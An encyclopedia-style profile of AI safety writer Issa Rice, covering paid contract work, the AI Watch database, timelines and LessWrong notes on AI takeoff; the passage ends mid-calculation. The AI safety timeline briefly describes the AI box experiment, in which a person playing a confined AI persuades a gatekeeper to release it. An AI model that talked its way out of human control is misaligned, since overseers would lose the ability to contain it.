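# Issa Rice: contract researcher and writer on AI safety

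## Career and contract work for Vipul Naik

Issa Rice is a researcher and programmer who builds public reference websites about AI safety and effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Rice also writes about both subjects under the name riceissa on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and on LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and AI. Many of the posts concern AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Some deal with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI.

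Since 2015 Rice has done paid contract work for Vipul Naik, who uses personal money to commission research, data and reference articles for the public web. Most of the available information about this arrangement comes from the two of them, so it is detailed, but neither is a disinterested source when praising the other.

Rice's collaboration with Naik began informally. In *Portfolio of Issa Rice*, Rice describes starting a wiki as a college freshman, with Naik's guidance, about which of the world's problems deserve effort first. Naik writes in *Contract work* that he made the first payments in 2015, to Rice and another writer, Alex K. Chen, mostly for creating online content. The volume of work grew in 2016, when Rice wrote Wikipedia articles and researched GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities and recommends a few to donors. Naik sponsored the GiveWell research from June, and it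 led to write-ups of the organisation's executive pay, staff growth and June 2016 board meeting.

The Wikipedia work stopped in March 2017. By July Rice was writing code for the Donations List Website, Naik's public record of who has given how much to which charity. Other projects from these years include AI Watch, a directory of people and organisations in AI safety, and a series of questions and notes on LessWrong about alignment and AI takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it). Rice also co-wrote a post for the collaborative project Modeling Transformative AI Risk. In December 2021 Naik still counted Rice and Sebastian Sanchez as the two main active workers, and according to Naik's log, Rice finished two small data jobs in March 2025. Rice's portfolio lists AI safety as the current main interest and global health, the subject of much of the early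 paid work, as no longer active.

### How the contract work ran

Naik developed his payment system through trial and error, and Rice helped design it as well as doing the work. In *Sponsored Wikipedia editing*, Naik describes the first deal, which began with Chen in April 2015. Chen earned $1 for every 1,000 views of Wikipedia pages he had created before 2015 and $1 for every 500 views of new ones. He also earned a one-time fee, normally $25, for each page that Naik had requested or approved and that met Naik's standard. Rice helped with the mechanics, suggested pages for Chen to write and advised both sides.

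Naik suggested many pages, but Chen mostly wrote about what interested him, often too briefly to earn the fee, and he still received the page-view money. So Naik tried a shorter list of pages, each with a higher price and a deadline. He offered $60 for a timeline of Uber. Chen missed the deadline, Naik extended it twice and cut the price each time, and Chen earned $35 for the finished page.

After consulting Rice, Naik redesigned the system again for 2016. He halved the pay per view for Chen's oldest pages, which shifted the reward towards commissioned work. Naik now kept a standing list of priced articles, and by any given Sunday Chen had to have finished at least as many articles that year as the number of weeks gone by, minus an offset. With an offset of two, Chen would have needed eight articles by the tenth Sunday, but could pick which eight. This gave Naik a steady stream of pages and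 let Chen plan ahead, and Naik thought the change had helped them both.

That same year Naik began paying Rice by the article. Naik set the broad areas, such as global health and poverty alleviation, and Rice chose many of the individual topics. When Rice took on an unfamiliar subject, Naik explained the basics, helped find sources and reviewed the page before it went up. In May 2016 Naik was publicly tracking each main writer's edits, and what he owed for them, on GitHub. By December he had a contract work portal, a website that lists each task with its worker, date, topic and payment. The portal's code is also public.

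The pay consisted of task payments and a stipend, a regular payment for working time. Naik had already mentioned in April 2016 that some of his writers received extra money for page views or for being generally available.

One entry will show how the log works. On 2 March 2025 Rice finished a script for processing nutrition data. Naik, in *Contract work related to topic Data for Vipul Naik*, classes it as coding and notes a time limit of five hours. Rice used all five, over two days, at $12 an hour, so the payment was 5 × $12 = $60. The entry also links to the change in the code itself, so an outsider can look at what the $60 bought. Naik files three other tasks under the same topic, all of them Rice's:

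| Finished | Task | Time and rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July 2017 | Code for the Donations List Website, including the merging of duplicate recipients | About 5.5 working days, no hourly rate given | $300.00 |
| 3 May 2020 | Analysis of view counts on wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 3 hours at $7.50 | $22.50 |
| 2 March 2025 | Script for nutrition data | 5 hours at $12 | $60.00 |
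| 2 March 2025 | Weights and volumes for a list of foods | 1 hour 48 minutes at $12 | $21.60 |

Rice's yearly totals for this topic are $300 in 2017, $22.50 in 2020 and $81.60 in 2025, for a total of $404.10. The portal's yearly figures don't always show when Rice did the work, because Naik enters a payment under the date of completion. Rice did most of the wikiHow analysis in September 2018, but the topic shows no payment for that year.

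The hourly rate rose 60 per cent between the wikiHow job and the 2025 jobs. The 2017 coding comes to about $55 a working day, which is low for programming. That would be roughly $7 an hour for eight-hour days, but the log doesn't include the hours worked.

"Data" is a very small part of what Naik has paid for. Naik estimates that he had funded about $175,000 of contract work by December 2021. That total covers every worker since 2015, including Chen and Sanchez, so it is an upper limit on what Rice had earned from him by then and a poor estimate of the actual amount.

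### The Wikipedia pages, and why Rice wrote them

In April 2016, Rice had recently finished Wikipedia's timeline of global health and was starting one on deworming, the treatment of parasitic worm infections. Rice also wrote the article on the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. Naik, who paid for the article, called it "great". Rice's other subjects included taxation and immigration, and Naik described freer migration as a top personal interest.

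Naik had two reasons for wanting global health covered. The first was practical. Three of GiveWell's four top charities worked in the field and had together received more than $50 million in donations in 2015, but a donor who wanted the history behind them would find little that was both good and quick to read. An encyclopedia article could collect the scattered material and save the next person several hours. His second reason was more speculative. Global health had gone from a strange, cutting-edge idea to the safe choice for philanthropists, and Naik thought its history might offer some insight into how other causes, such as animal welfare, research on ageing and existential risk, could do the same.

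Rice cared about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Rice writes in the portfolio that reducing such risks had always seemed the more important way to improve the world. Never a "true believer" in global health, Rice found the work "quite demotivating at times", but did it to get research experience, work with Naik and build up some savings. Rice also enjoyed researching and writing, whatever the subject.

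I̶t seems fair to take this account more or less at face value.

Rice had no obvious reason to pretend to be unenthusiastic about work that a friend and patron had paid for. The low hourly rates make more sense if Rice also valued the experience.

An earlier statement by Rice is warmer, perhaps partly because it was a reply to a recruitment post. On 17 April 2016, Naik, who had more money than writers to spend it on, advertised on the EA Forum for more people to write for Wikipedia. Rice, whom Naik was already paying to write, commented that working with Naik was generally positive and enjoyable. Rice had started with virtually no experience of editing Wikipedia, but was soon creating pages after Naik explained conventions that a newcomer wouldn't guess, such as drafting a page in one's own user space and supplying enough citations. Although the comment would help Naik recruit, Rice admitted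 to being "still uncertain" about the impact of writing for Wikipedia compared with other things one could do. Rice was surer that the work offered a chance to gain expertise while earning money.

The doubt is reasonable, and the arrangement offered no easy way to settle it. Page views don't show whether reading a timeline of global health changed a donor's giving, which was the sort of effect Naik hoped for.

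Rice also gave feedback on pages that some of the other paid writers were preparing. Sanchez, a friend of Naik's, heard about the work through the April advertisement and wrote timelines of malaria and cholera. Rice's friend Ethan, whom Naik was also paying by the article, recruited a group of high school students that summer, but none continued into the autumn. A second advertisement in December, for writers on global health, brought in no new writers.

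### The end of the paid editing

Naik writes that the experiment came to "an abrupt end" three months later, in March 2017, after causing controversy among Wikipedia's editors. They discussed it on two noticeboards, one for conflicts of interest and one for incidents that need an administrator.

Wikipedia allows paid editing, but its conflict of interest guideline requires paid editors to disclose who is paying them and strongly discourages them from editing the affected articles directly. They may propose changes on an article's talk page instead. Naik had listed writers' names and prices publicly. His practice of paying people to produce whole articles is harder to reconcile with the advice against direct editing, though the rules may have been different in 2017.

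Some of the argument survives in Wikipedia's deletion review log, *Deletion review/Log/2017 March* (2017), where editors contest the removal of pages. On 18 March, one editor objected that an administrator had deleted timelines of Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat and LinkedIn as advertising, using speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. The editor argued that speedy deletion is for unambiguous cases and that two other administrators had already told the first that this wasn't one. The editor would have accepted an ordinary deletion debate. The editor added that the same administrator had speedily deleted the article on GiveWell, and that the conflict-of-interest noticeboard already had a thread on many similar articles.

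According to an entry from 9 March, almost certainly about the GiveWell case, the complaint was that people with a conflict of interest had done a substantial amount of the editing and that some of the language read as puffery. By this account, the administrator agreed that Wikipedia should have an article on the subject and wanted to start from scratch. The editor who asked for the page to be restored thought a flawed article with a warning notice was better than none. On 29 March another editor listed more deleted timelines and recommended restoring them, because the earlier review had shown that the deletions were controversial.

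None of these entries connects the company timelines to Rice. Those timelines look more like the ones on Reddit and Uber that Chen had written for Naik. The log is better evidence of how some editors viewed this kind of article than of any fault in Rice's pages.

Naik stopped sponsoring content on Wikipedia, although much of what he had paid for stayed up. Some of the work moved to the Timelines Wiki, a site that Rice manages and Naik partly funds, where Wikipedia's rules on paid editing don't apply.

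## Databases, timelines and study websites

Rice began work on AI Watch, the AI safety directory, on 23 October 2017, seven months after the paid Wikipedia editing stopped. Outsiders have visibly used it more than Rice's other projects.

Rice had three reasons for building it. People kept saying that the world had only about 60 AI safety researchers, depending on how one counted, without producing a list of them. Rice thought that if the number was that small, a list shouldn't be hard to make. Rice was also deciding whether to work on AI safety, and wanted a detailed picture of who was in the field, where they worked and how many others were trying to enter it. Finally, there seemed to be demand, since Ben Henry's annual reviews of the AI safety literature and Sebastian Farquhar's blog post on the field's funding were popular. Rice cites the reviews for 2016, 2017 and 2018, but only the first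 had come out by October 2017, so demand probably better explains why Rice continued than why Rice started.

### What goes into AI Watch

The database began with three tables, for people, organisations and positions. Each position links a person to an organisation under a job title, so one person can have several. It now also has tables for products (such as interactive tools and datasets), documents and research agendas. The data is stored in MySQL, and PHP code turns it into web pages. Rice wrote the website code, while Naik, Sebastian Sanchez and Amana Rice helped with the data. Naik paid for the work, partly through the stipend. All the code and data are on GitHub and in the public domain.

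Rice says on AI Watch's About page that the site has no firm criteria for inclusion, only best guesses. When deciding whether to list a person, Rice looks for public work on AI safety that is either new or an original summary. This can be a paper, a book, a flowchart, a Facebook post or a substantial comment on someone else's blog, but not a rehash of standard arguments or a journalist's report of a paper. Rice also considers whose names recur in discussions and on lists of workshop participants. The site includes office managers at AI safety organisations, although Rice wouldn't list anyone for doing the same job elsewhere.

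So AI Watch can't settle whether there were 60 researchers. A couple of blog posts may be enough to get someone listed, which Rice calls "a fairly low bar", and a higher bar would give a smaller number. But readers who disagree with Rice's bar can go through the names and apply their own.

An organisation qualifies for AI Watch if it has stated an interest in AI safety, and preferably done some work on it. Organisations that work only partly on AI safety are harder to handle. If a company is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever a person can), Rice tries to list only its safety staff, but lists everyone if it is unclear who they are. A company that names 200 employees on its website, ten of whom work on safety, might therefore have ten rows or 200, depending on how much it has published about its teams.

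Rice left funders out because Naik's Donations List Website already covered some of them, and hoped to connect the two sites eventually. Rice's notes in the code repository include a small part of that connection, a command that extracts the launch dates, key people and websites of AI risk organisations from the donations database.

According to Rice, AI Watch includes the main organisations but is missing many independent researchers, former employees and interns. Most organisations don't list interns on their team pages, so someone has to search for each name. Many positions also have no start or end date, which is a serious gap because Rice wanted to add a graph of how many people had entered and left AI safety. Rice also worried that the site might end up tracking the wrong thing, or that the whole field might go in the wrong direction and the site with it. Rice hadn't thought about this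 much, and was "pretty mindlessly just adding things" in the meantime.

People can email Naik to ask for their information to be removed, but they need a good reason for privacy, such as a move into mental health work, where future clients shouldn't be able to look up a therapist's past. The information must also be hard to find elsewhere, or already being removed from the other places where it appears, so a public LinkedIn profile is enough to defeat a request. The policy isn't binding, and Rice and Naik may change it without notice. Even if a request succeeds, the deleted row remains in the project's public history on GitHub and in any copies other people have made.

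### From discovery to listing

In a hypothetical case, a researcher named Maria Holt posts an original argument about AI alignment on LessWrong and joins the fictional Northfield Institute as a research fellow in March 2025. A contributor to AI Watch sees the post and looks for Holt on the institute's team page. If the page has moved or changed, the contributor can look up an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. LinkedIn shows the month Holt started.

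The contributor then opens the text file for the Northfield Institute and adds a row with Holt's name, employer, job title, dates and sources. MySQL requires a full date, so the contributor enters 1 March 2025 and puts "month" in a separate column to show that the day is a placeholder. The contributor leaves the end date empty.

Next, the contributor reloads the database on their own computer to catch formatting mistakes, following the instructions in AI Watch's code repository. Beginners may not know that the program loads only files on a fixed list. If the Northfield file is new and the contributor forgets to add it to the list, MySQL reports no error and Holt never appears. If the database loads correctly, the contributor uploads the change to GitHub. Rice then runs a script on the server that downloads the change and rebuilds the database, which adds Holt to the website.

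Contributors can also search for common errors. One search finds people at the same organisation who share a surname, which would catch a second entry for "M. Holt" but also flag two unrelated Holts. Another finds anyone with two open positions at one organisation, as Holt would have if she became a senior fellow and the contributor added the new job without ending the old one. If Holt leaves and nobody notices, neither search will detect the error, because she still has a single open position like any current employee.

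### How 80,000 Hours used the data

The best evidence of outside use comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Its 2022 profile of AI risk, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated how many people were working directly on the problem. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the profile, went through the organisations in AI Watch and guessed what proportion of each one's listed staff did such work. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), a separate attempt at a headcount, gives his total as about 300, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 to 1,500.

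In the comments on that second post, a reader who had recently checked AI Watch complained that it lacked several active researchers and, apparently, whole organisations such as Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center. The reader found it strange that prominent introductions to AI safety relied on it. The complaint seems fair and more worrying than the gaps Rice had admitted, since Rice believed the main organisations were covered.

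Hilton raised the estimate to 400 in December 2022 and explained the new method in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023). AI Watch was now one of three inputs. The other two came from earlier headcounts by Gavin Leech and Stephen McAleese, which Hilton adapted. Each input gave a number of full-time equivalents, so that two half-time researchers count as one:

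| Input | Technical safety: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy: mean (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton combined the three numbers for each area using a geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. This gives (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312 for technical safety and (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107 for governance and strategy. The sum is about 420, which Hilton rounded to 400, with an interval of 200 to 1,000.

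Without AI Watch, the same calculation gives about 480, so the errors in Rice's database probably had little effect on the headline figure. They matter more for the breakdown by type of work. Technical research makes up 56 per cent of the AI Watch total, compared with 85 per cent of Leech's and 77 per cent of McAleese's.

Hilton also used AI Watch to estimate the number of people in supporting roles, by comparing how many researchers and how many staff each organisation had in 2022. The mean was 770, but the interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so this part of the estimate is very imprecise. Hilton spent about two days on the whole estimate and acknowledged problems with the data. Missing organisations would make the AI Watch figure too low, while duplicate entries and people who had left would make it too high.

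More recent headcounts are larger. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time equivalents, using a new spreadsheet of organisations rather than AI Watch. 80,000 Hours replaced its 2022 article in 2025 (Qureshi, 2025, *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*). It now estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI, which include more than the risk of losing control of AI systems (*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*).

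### Org Watch and the Donations List Website

On 17 June 2018 Rice began adding positions outside AI safety to the same database. A second website, Org Watch, went live four days later. The two sites share code and data, and the web address determines which version a visitor gets.

Rice's reasons for Org Watch were entirely different from those for AI Watch. Rice wanted the new site to help people understand where an organisation was heading by putting its growth, changes of direction and outside commentary in one place. That could be useful to someone who follows the organisation's work or is thinking of applying for a job there. The database can therefore hold documents about hiring, departures and mistakes as well as lists of staff. One entry summarises a former intern's account of the good and bad sides of working at Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat.

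Rice describes the criteria for inclusion in Org Watch as "completely arbitrary". The data files cover animal welfare groups, effective altruism retreats and an organisation concerned with volcanoes, among others. Readers can use the site to look up a particular organisation, but a count of everyone listed wouldn't be meaningful.

The design of both sites is based on Naik's Donations List Website. Rice's work on that site includes its tutorial and code that collects grant records from foundations' websites and puts them into a usable form. Before the site existed, people in effective altruism announced their donations on personal blogs or the EA Forum, and anyone who wanted to compare them had to find the posts one by one.

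AI Watch and Org Watch were still changing in 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *AI Watch and Org Watch*, a page from a service that indexes open-source projects, dates the latest upload to 30 January 2026. It doesn't name the uploader, who may have been a contributor other than Rice. Notes in the data files record checks of individual organisations as late as August 2025. The project had 138 open issues in January, but Rice uses issues to list planned work as well as faults.

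### The Timelines Wiki

Rice recommends writing a timeline as the first step in learning about a topic. Each event has an obvious place in the timeline, so the writer can read sources in any order and still end up with a chronological account. Someone who starts out confused can therefore build up a history piece by piece. Rice thinks many people skip this "due diligence" and stay confused because they don't know the basic events.

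The argument comes from experience rather than any test, and it suits some subjects better than others. A timeline can show when an organisation changed its name or lost a funder, but it is less help in explaining why something happened. It is also less help with a subject such as decision theory, for which Rice has made a timeline, where the order of publication may matter less than how the arguments fit together.

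Rice wrote only a small fraction of the Timelines Wiki and thinks Sanchez wrote most of the timelines. Rice's own subjects include Bitcoin, libertarian think tanks and the publications of individual writers on AI risk. Another timeline covers the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Rice later used it and a few internet searches to answer a question about the center's history.

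Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* has an experimental list of sample questions, like the reading questions in a textbook, for visitors who aren't sure what they want to know. The timeline has focused coverage only up to November 2021, so it's a poor guide to what MIRI has done since.

The timeline of AI safety is more up to date. The effective altruism writer Pablo Stafforini lists it in an online bibliography as Rice's *Timeline of AI safety* (2017), with a date of 25 July, three months before AI Watch. It opens with a summary of five periods, then gives highlights for each year from 2013 and a full table of events. These rows, with the details shortened, come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*:

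| Year | Month and date | Event type | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | June | Publication | Samuel Butler suggests that intelligent machines will eventually supplant humans |
| 1947 | July | Fictional portrayal | In a story by Jack Williamson, robots take over much of the world in order to make humans happy |
| 2000 | July 27 | Organization | Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others found MIRI, under an earlier name |
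| 2002 | March 8 | AI box | Yudkowsky runs the first AI box experiment, and the "AI" gets out |
| 2025 | April 3 | Publication | Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues publish "AI 2027", a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 |

In an AI box experiment, one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to release it. The full table has footnotes for most events, so readers can check those rows themselves.

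The contributors tried to include every important story and scientific speculation from before 2000, and have been more selective about later commentary. They add a row for the launch of each AI safety organisation where they can, and include most grants from Open Philanthropy. They also keep a public list of what is missing, such as more work by particular technical researchers. Rice, or whoever added that item, didn't know the work well enough to decide what mattered most.

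Rice wrote the first version of the timeline, but Naik has since expanded it considerably and Sanchez added graphs, so Rice shouldn't be credited with the rows from 2025. Rice made much the same point when sharing it on LessWrong, in a post also titled *Timeline of AI safety*, and asked readers how useful such a timeline was. One replied that a similar timeline of near-term safety engineering would give them a good part of a paper they were working on. Another, who found the earlier history more interesting, asked why the highlights began only in 2013. The answer was that there were too few events per year before then, and that the full table went back much further.

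### Other wikis, forum tools and mathematics

The Cause Prioritization Wiki, which Rice started as a freshman, was more ambitious than the timelines. Some organisations were working out which problems deserved the most effort but publishing little of their reasoning, and Rice wanted a group of volunteers to do the same work in public. The wiki made less progress than Rice had hoped. Few people were willing to put in that much effort, and Rice was also busy with several other projects and school. On the sites that did better, contributors could add one row at a time, and Naik paid them to do it.

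Rice has also built an alternative reader for LessWrong and the EA Forum that works without JavaScript, the code that makes many web pages interactive and often slow. Org Watch links to some EA Forum posts through this reader. Rice analysed LessWrong's traffic from February 2009, when it opened, to January 2017. Rice also wrote the script that produces the summary table on the front page of the Timelines Wiki, which includes page views.

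Much of Rice's other work is about learning mathematics without a teacher. Rice enjoys learning but dislikes school, despite doing well there, and prefers self-paced study. On the blog *Tao Analysis Solutions*, Rice posts answers to the exercises in *Analysis I*, a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao that develops the theory behind calculus from first principles. A companion site has flashcards for the book.

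The flashcards use spaced repetition, in which a learner reviews a question at growing intervals to remember the answer for longer with less work. They run on Orbit, a tool for putting review questions inside a web page. Rice used it in an explanation of the material conditional, the version of "if A, then B" used in formal logic, which is true whenever A is false. "If 2 is odd, then 3 is even" is therefore true, which most beginners find absurd. Questions appear throughout the text, and readers can review them later. Rice had long wanted to explain the subject, and used the piece to test ideas about how to write good explanations.

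Rice has also developed spaced proof review, a method for understanding mathematics deeply and retaining that understanding. In separate notes on mathematics, Rice sets ideas out in tables, describes how to picture them and explains the same thing in several ways, because textbooks seldom do. Rice has written about study techniques for the Learning Subwiki, which Naik hosts, but considers those pages "pretty incomplete".

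## Questions on LessWrong and notes on AI takeoff

Rice's posts on LessWrong run from at least April 2017 to May 2024. The early ones mostly announce reference material, such as the timelines and the analysis of the site's traffic. From September 2019, Rice wrote mainly about AI alignment, often posting questions instead of essays. Two posts from 2022 discuss how to get people to write better explanations, and the posts from 2023 and 2024 are mostly about research into chronic illness. The highest-scoring post on AI, with 85 points from reader votes, is a June 2020 analysis of the dispute over MIRI's research.

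Rice has written 11 posts and 97 comments on the EA Forum. In a January 2021 post, Rice asked why effective altruists use the "cause area" as their unit of analysis. In many of the comments, Rice asks someone to explain a decision or fill in a missing step. Rice asked one writer why people should store a month of food rather than two weeks or three months, and asked the managers of a grant fund what their grantees would do when the money ran out. Rice also checks other people's arithmetic. When the percentages for global poverty in one survey added up to 148.7, Rice pointed out that the table was counting some people twice.

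A longer exchange concerned the Shapley value, a formula for dividing the credit for a joint achievement. Each person's share is what they would add to the group, averaged over every order in which its members could join. Leibniz could have invented calculus himself, so he gets some credit under the formula even if Newton got there first. But he could also have invented infinitely many other things, so Rice asked whether his total credit would be infinite even if he had invented nothing. Another commenter suggested treating all the possible inventions as one large game. This removes the infinity, because the shares add up to the game's total value, which is finite since nobody has time to invent everything. Rice still thought that a good measure of value shouldn't depend on how one splits up the games. When someone registered disagreement with the question itself, Rice called that "super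 aggressive and also nonsensical".

Rice takes part in these communities mainly online. In another comment, Rice asked how people who mainly take part online could keep up with ideas that circulate in person long before anyone writes them up. This may partly explain Rice's habit of asking questions, since a public question can get an insider to write something down.

### Four questions about alignment

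| Question on LessWrong | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it harder to become a MIRI mathematician in 2019 compared to in 2013? | 29 October 2019 | 65 | 3 |
| What are some exercises for building/generating intuitions about key disagreements in AI alignment? | 16 March 2020 | 18 | 2 |
| How does iterated amplification exceed human abilities? | 2 May 2020 | 19 | 9 |
| Source code size vs learned model size in ML and in humans? | 20 May 2020 | 11 | 6 |

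Rice's most popular question, about hiring at MIRI, got some of the least informative answers. As far as Rice could tell, MIRI hadn't hired a new mathematician since mid-2017. Rice compared this with Nate Soares, a Google engineer with no experience of mathematical research when he came to agree with MIRI's views in mid-2013. Soares spent five months studying logic and related subjects, and by April 2014 he was a research fellow at MIRI. Rice asked whether Soares would have got the job if he had discovered LessWrong in 2019, and suggested several reasons why he might not have, including MIRI's new secrecy and the end of its workshops. More funding and more interest in the field couldn't explain the lack of hires, because both should have led to more hiring.

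One person hoped that someone from MIRI would answer, but nobody said they were from MIRI. Another, whose background resembled Soares's, had concluded that MIRI was "full" and was going to get a mathematics degree. A third thought that many people could produce relevant work occasionally, but very few could do so often enough to justify a full-time job. These explanations are plausible, but they are guesses by people who weren't doing the hiring.

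The question about iterated amplification went better. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes the method as a way to train AI on goals too complicated for people to specify directly. In the amplification step, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and passes them to copies of the current AI system. In the distillation step, developers train a faster system to reproduce the combined answers. They then repeat the process with the new system. When OpenAI published the idea, it had finished experiments only on toy problems.

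Rice had originally assumed that the first trained system would be about as capable as a human. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher behind the method, had since explained that it would be better than people at some things and worse at others. Rice therefore asked how many rounds it would take to produce a system that exceeded people at almost everything, what held the early systems back, and how later rounds got past that.

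Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered with a simpler version that leaves out distillation. The first agent is Shah himself, with one day to answer a question, and his time doubles with each round. The target is an "Issa-level" answer, meaning one as good as Rice's after a day. At first Shah would do better than Rice on questions about Berkeley culture and worse on questions about Wikipedia culture. After 13 rounds he would have 2^13 = 8,192 days, or about 22 years, which he hoped would be enough to catch up with Rice on any topic.

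Rice then asked why, if a system could learn to match the slow, amplified Shah by watching him, it couldn't learn directly from Rice. Shah replied that it could, but that alternating between producing better examples and training on them would be much more efficient. That settled most of the technical confusion. Rice wondered why efficiency got so little attention in the standard explanations, and Shah agreed that the relevant posts were scattered. Shah's answer also depends on the unproven hypothesis that people can break down even intuitive expert reasoning into explicit steps. Another respondent said they would be surprised if such a process, built from people of median mathematical ability, could prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

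An earlier post, *Deliberation as a method to find the "actual preferences" of humans* (October 2019), compares eight proposals for working out what people really want, from having them think for a long time to having an AI system predict what they would conclude. Rice understood the individual proposals better afterward but was still unsure which of them Christiano had in mind.

Rice's question about source code grew out of an old dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Hanson expected advanced AI to need a lot of specialised knowledge that people would add piece by piece, while Yudkowsky expected a fairly small core that could learn the rest. Rice wanted to compare the number of bits in a system's source code ("architecture") with the number in what it learns ("content"). Rice thought a sudden jump in ability would be more likely if 500 lines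 of Python were enough to start a general AI than if it took gigabytes of code, because a shorter program would leave less room for small improvements.

One respondent loosely estimated the learned part of AlphaZero, a system that plays board games, at 300 megabytes. The most useful reply objected that the size of a learned model is a poor measure of how much people had to work out, since a programmer can change a network from 10 layers to 100 by typing one more zero. It suggested counting the hours of programming that go into specialised knowledge instead. This is a better test of Hanson's view, which is about what people have to build by hand.

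Rice asked the question about exercises out of frustration. In the working note *List of disagreements in AI safety*, Rice complains that the debates use very few examples, mainly chimpanzees and the Go-playing system AlphaGo, and often come down to intuitions that outsiders can't inspect. Rice had read many exchanges between Yudkowsky and Christiano, was no longer making much progress, and asked whether there were textbooks or historical cases that would give a reader the same intuitions. One person sensibly suggested looking at the metaphors each side used, but didn't offer a reading list.

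### Secret sauce and missing gear

Rice also addresses these disagreements on a personal wiki that collects arguments about AI takeoff. The pages are working notes, with reminders to check things and changes of mind left in. They are undated, but *Secret sauce for intelligence* mentions the language model GPT-3 and cites the source-code question, so Rice was still adding to it after 20 May 2020. A chapter Rice co-wrote cites both this note and its companion, *Missing gear for intelligence*, so both existed by August 2021.

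"Secret sauce" is the hypothesis that general intelligence depends on one or a few large insights. Its supporters think intelligence is simple enough to understand and that progress towards it comes in a few large steps. Rice also describes the disagreement in terms of specialisation. A company can specialise in making cars, but nobody can specialise in making everything a city contains. If intelligence is like a car, a small team might get far ahead by being good at intelligence itself, but if it is more like a city, the team would have to be good at thousands of separate things.

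"Missing gear" is the hypothesis that a small final change to an AI system could produce a sudden jump in ability, just as a nearly complete machine may not run until someone adds one small part. That change could be a minor design tweak, whereas a secret sauce would be a major discovery.

Rice gives the example of an AI that is useless for AI research at an IQ of 30 but can automate part of it at 35. The first project to reach 35 pulls ahead of the others, though gaining the extra five points needn't involve any discovery. Rice calls this version "payoff thresholds". Rice first wondered whether it was equivalent to a missing gear, then decided it was more general because it assumes nothing about what the final piece is. In a related scenario, many teams already have IQ 35 systems, but only one realises that such a system can speed up part of its research.

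Rice finds Yudkowsky's writings "somewhat ambiguous" between the two hypotheses. Some passages clearly favour a secret sauce. Yudkowsky wrote that architecture "is mostly about deep insights". He also thought someone could fairly quickly redevelop the skills people pick up from their culture, but that the "secrets of computational neuroscience" were harder.

Other passages sound more like a missing gear. Yudkowsky pointed out that removing a few gears that make up 2 per cent of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2 per cent. He also described a leading AI project turning a seven-day lead over its nearest competitor into an overwhelming advantage. From this, Rice infers that Yudkowsky didn't think the last step had to be a huge breakthrough. That inference seems weak, because two teams can make the same breakthrough a week apart. Rice also notes that Yudkowsky's comments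 on AlphaGo may not be evidence of a jump without a breakthrough, because Yudkowsky might regard AlphaGo as a breakthrough.

The passages may be compatible, since someone could believe both that AI needs several deep insights and that the last change before a jump will be small. Yudkowsky did reject the idea of a literal missing gear in human evolution, because evolution doesn't build a nearly complete machine and then add the last part.

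### The evidence for each hypothesis

Both of Rice's notes compare chimpanzees with humans. Humans are vastly better at science, although the two lineages separated fairly recently in evolutionary terms. This suggests that evolution added something important in a short time, but it doesn't show whether the jump came from one big innovation or a few minor adjustments.

The evolution of intelligence may not be evidence for a jump in AI. Evolution selected for reproductive success, and intelligence improved only when it helped with that. If AI researchers aim directly at general intelligence, they will probably build many mediocre versions before a good one. Christiano thinks they will aim at it directly if it helps with the tasks they care about. In *List of disagreements in AI safety*, Rice adds that the more researchers rely on a proxy, as evolution did, the more we should expect a discontinuity.

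Differences among scientists are better evidence for a missing gear. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on LessWrong, on the mathematician John von Neumann. Dai argues that von Neumann's brain must have had much the same architecture as a typical professor's, and couldn't have contained separate improvements to lots of different parts. A few design tweaks might therefore produce a similar improvement in AI, and a small project could find them first through luck or slightly greater talent. Rice makes a similar point about Kanzi, an ape who was much better at cognitive tasks than his peers. (Rice calls him a chimp, but he was a bonobo.)

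It is doubtful, though, that a shared architecture means only a few tweaks are needed. Two brains with the same general design can still differ in thousands of small ways, and von Neumann may have been lucky in many of them. An engineer trying to copy the result would then have to find many small changes.

Hanson's main argument against a secret sauce is that fields usually improve through many small innovations, and he saw no sign that AI was an exception. He invited his opponents to collect data on software projects and show that some class of AI programs had larger and more general gains. He also expected that, if a few insights drove machine learning, a few papers would have an unusually large share of the citations. This is one of the few arguments in Rice's notes that a researcher could test without waiting for advanced AI. Citations are an imperfect measure, though, because a paper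 can be widely cited without having improved any system much.

Supporters of the "secret sauce" view can point to insights the field of AI already has, such as Judea Pearl's work on causality, and suppose that a few more will be enough. Rice counters with the possibility of "prosaic AI", which is general AI built with roughly the techniques people already have. If prosaic AI is possible, either no large insights remain or the remaining ones will refine what researchers already know.

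The argument from the human genome is more mathematical. DNA has four letters, so each base pair carries at most 2 bits of information. With about 3 billion base pairs, the genome holds:

3,000,000,000 × 2 bits = 6,000,000,000 bits = 750,000,000 bytes, or 750 megabytes.

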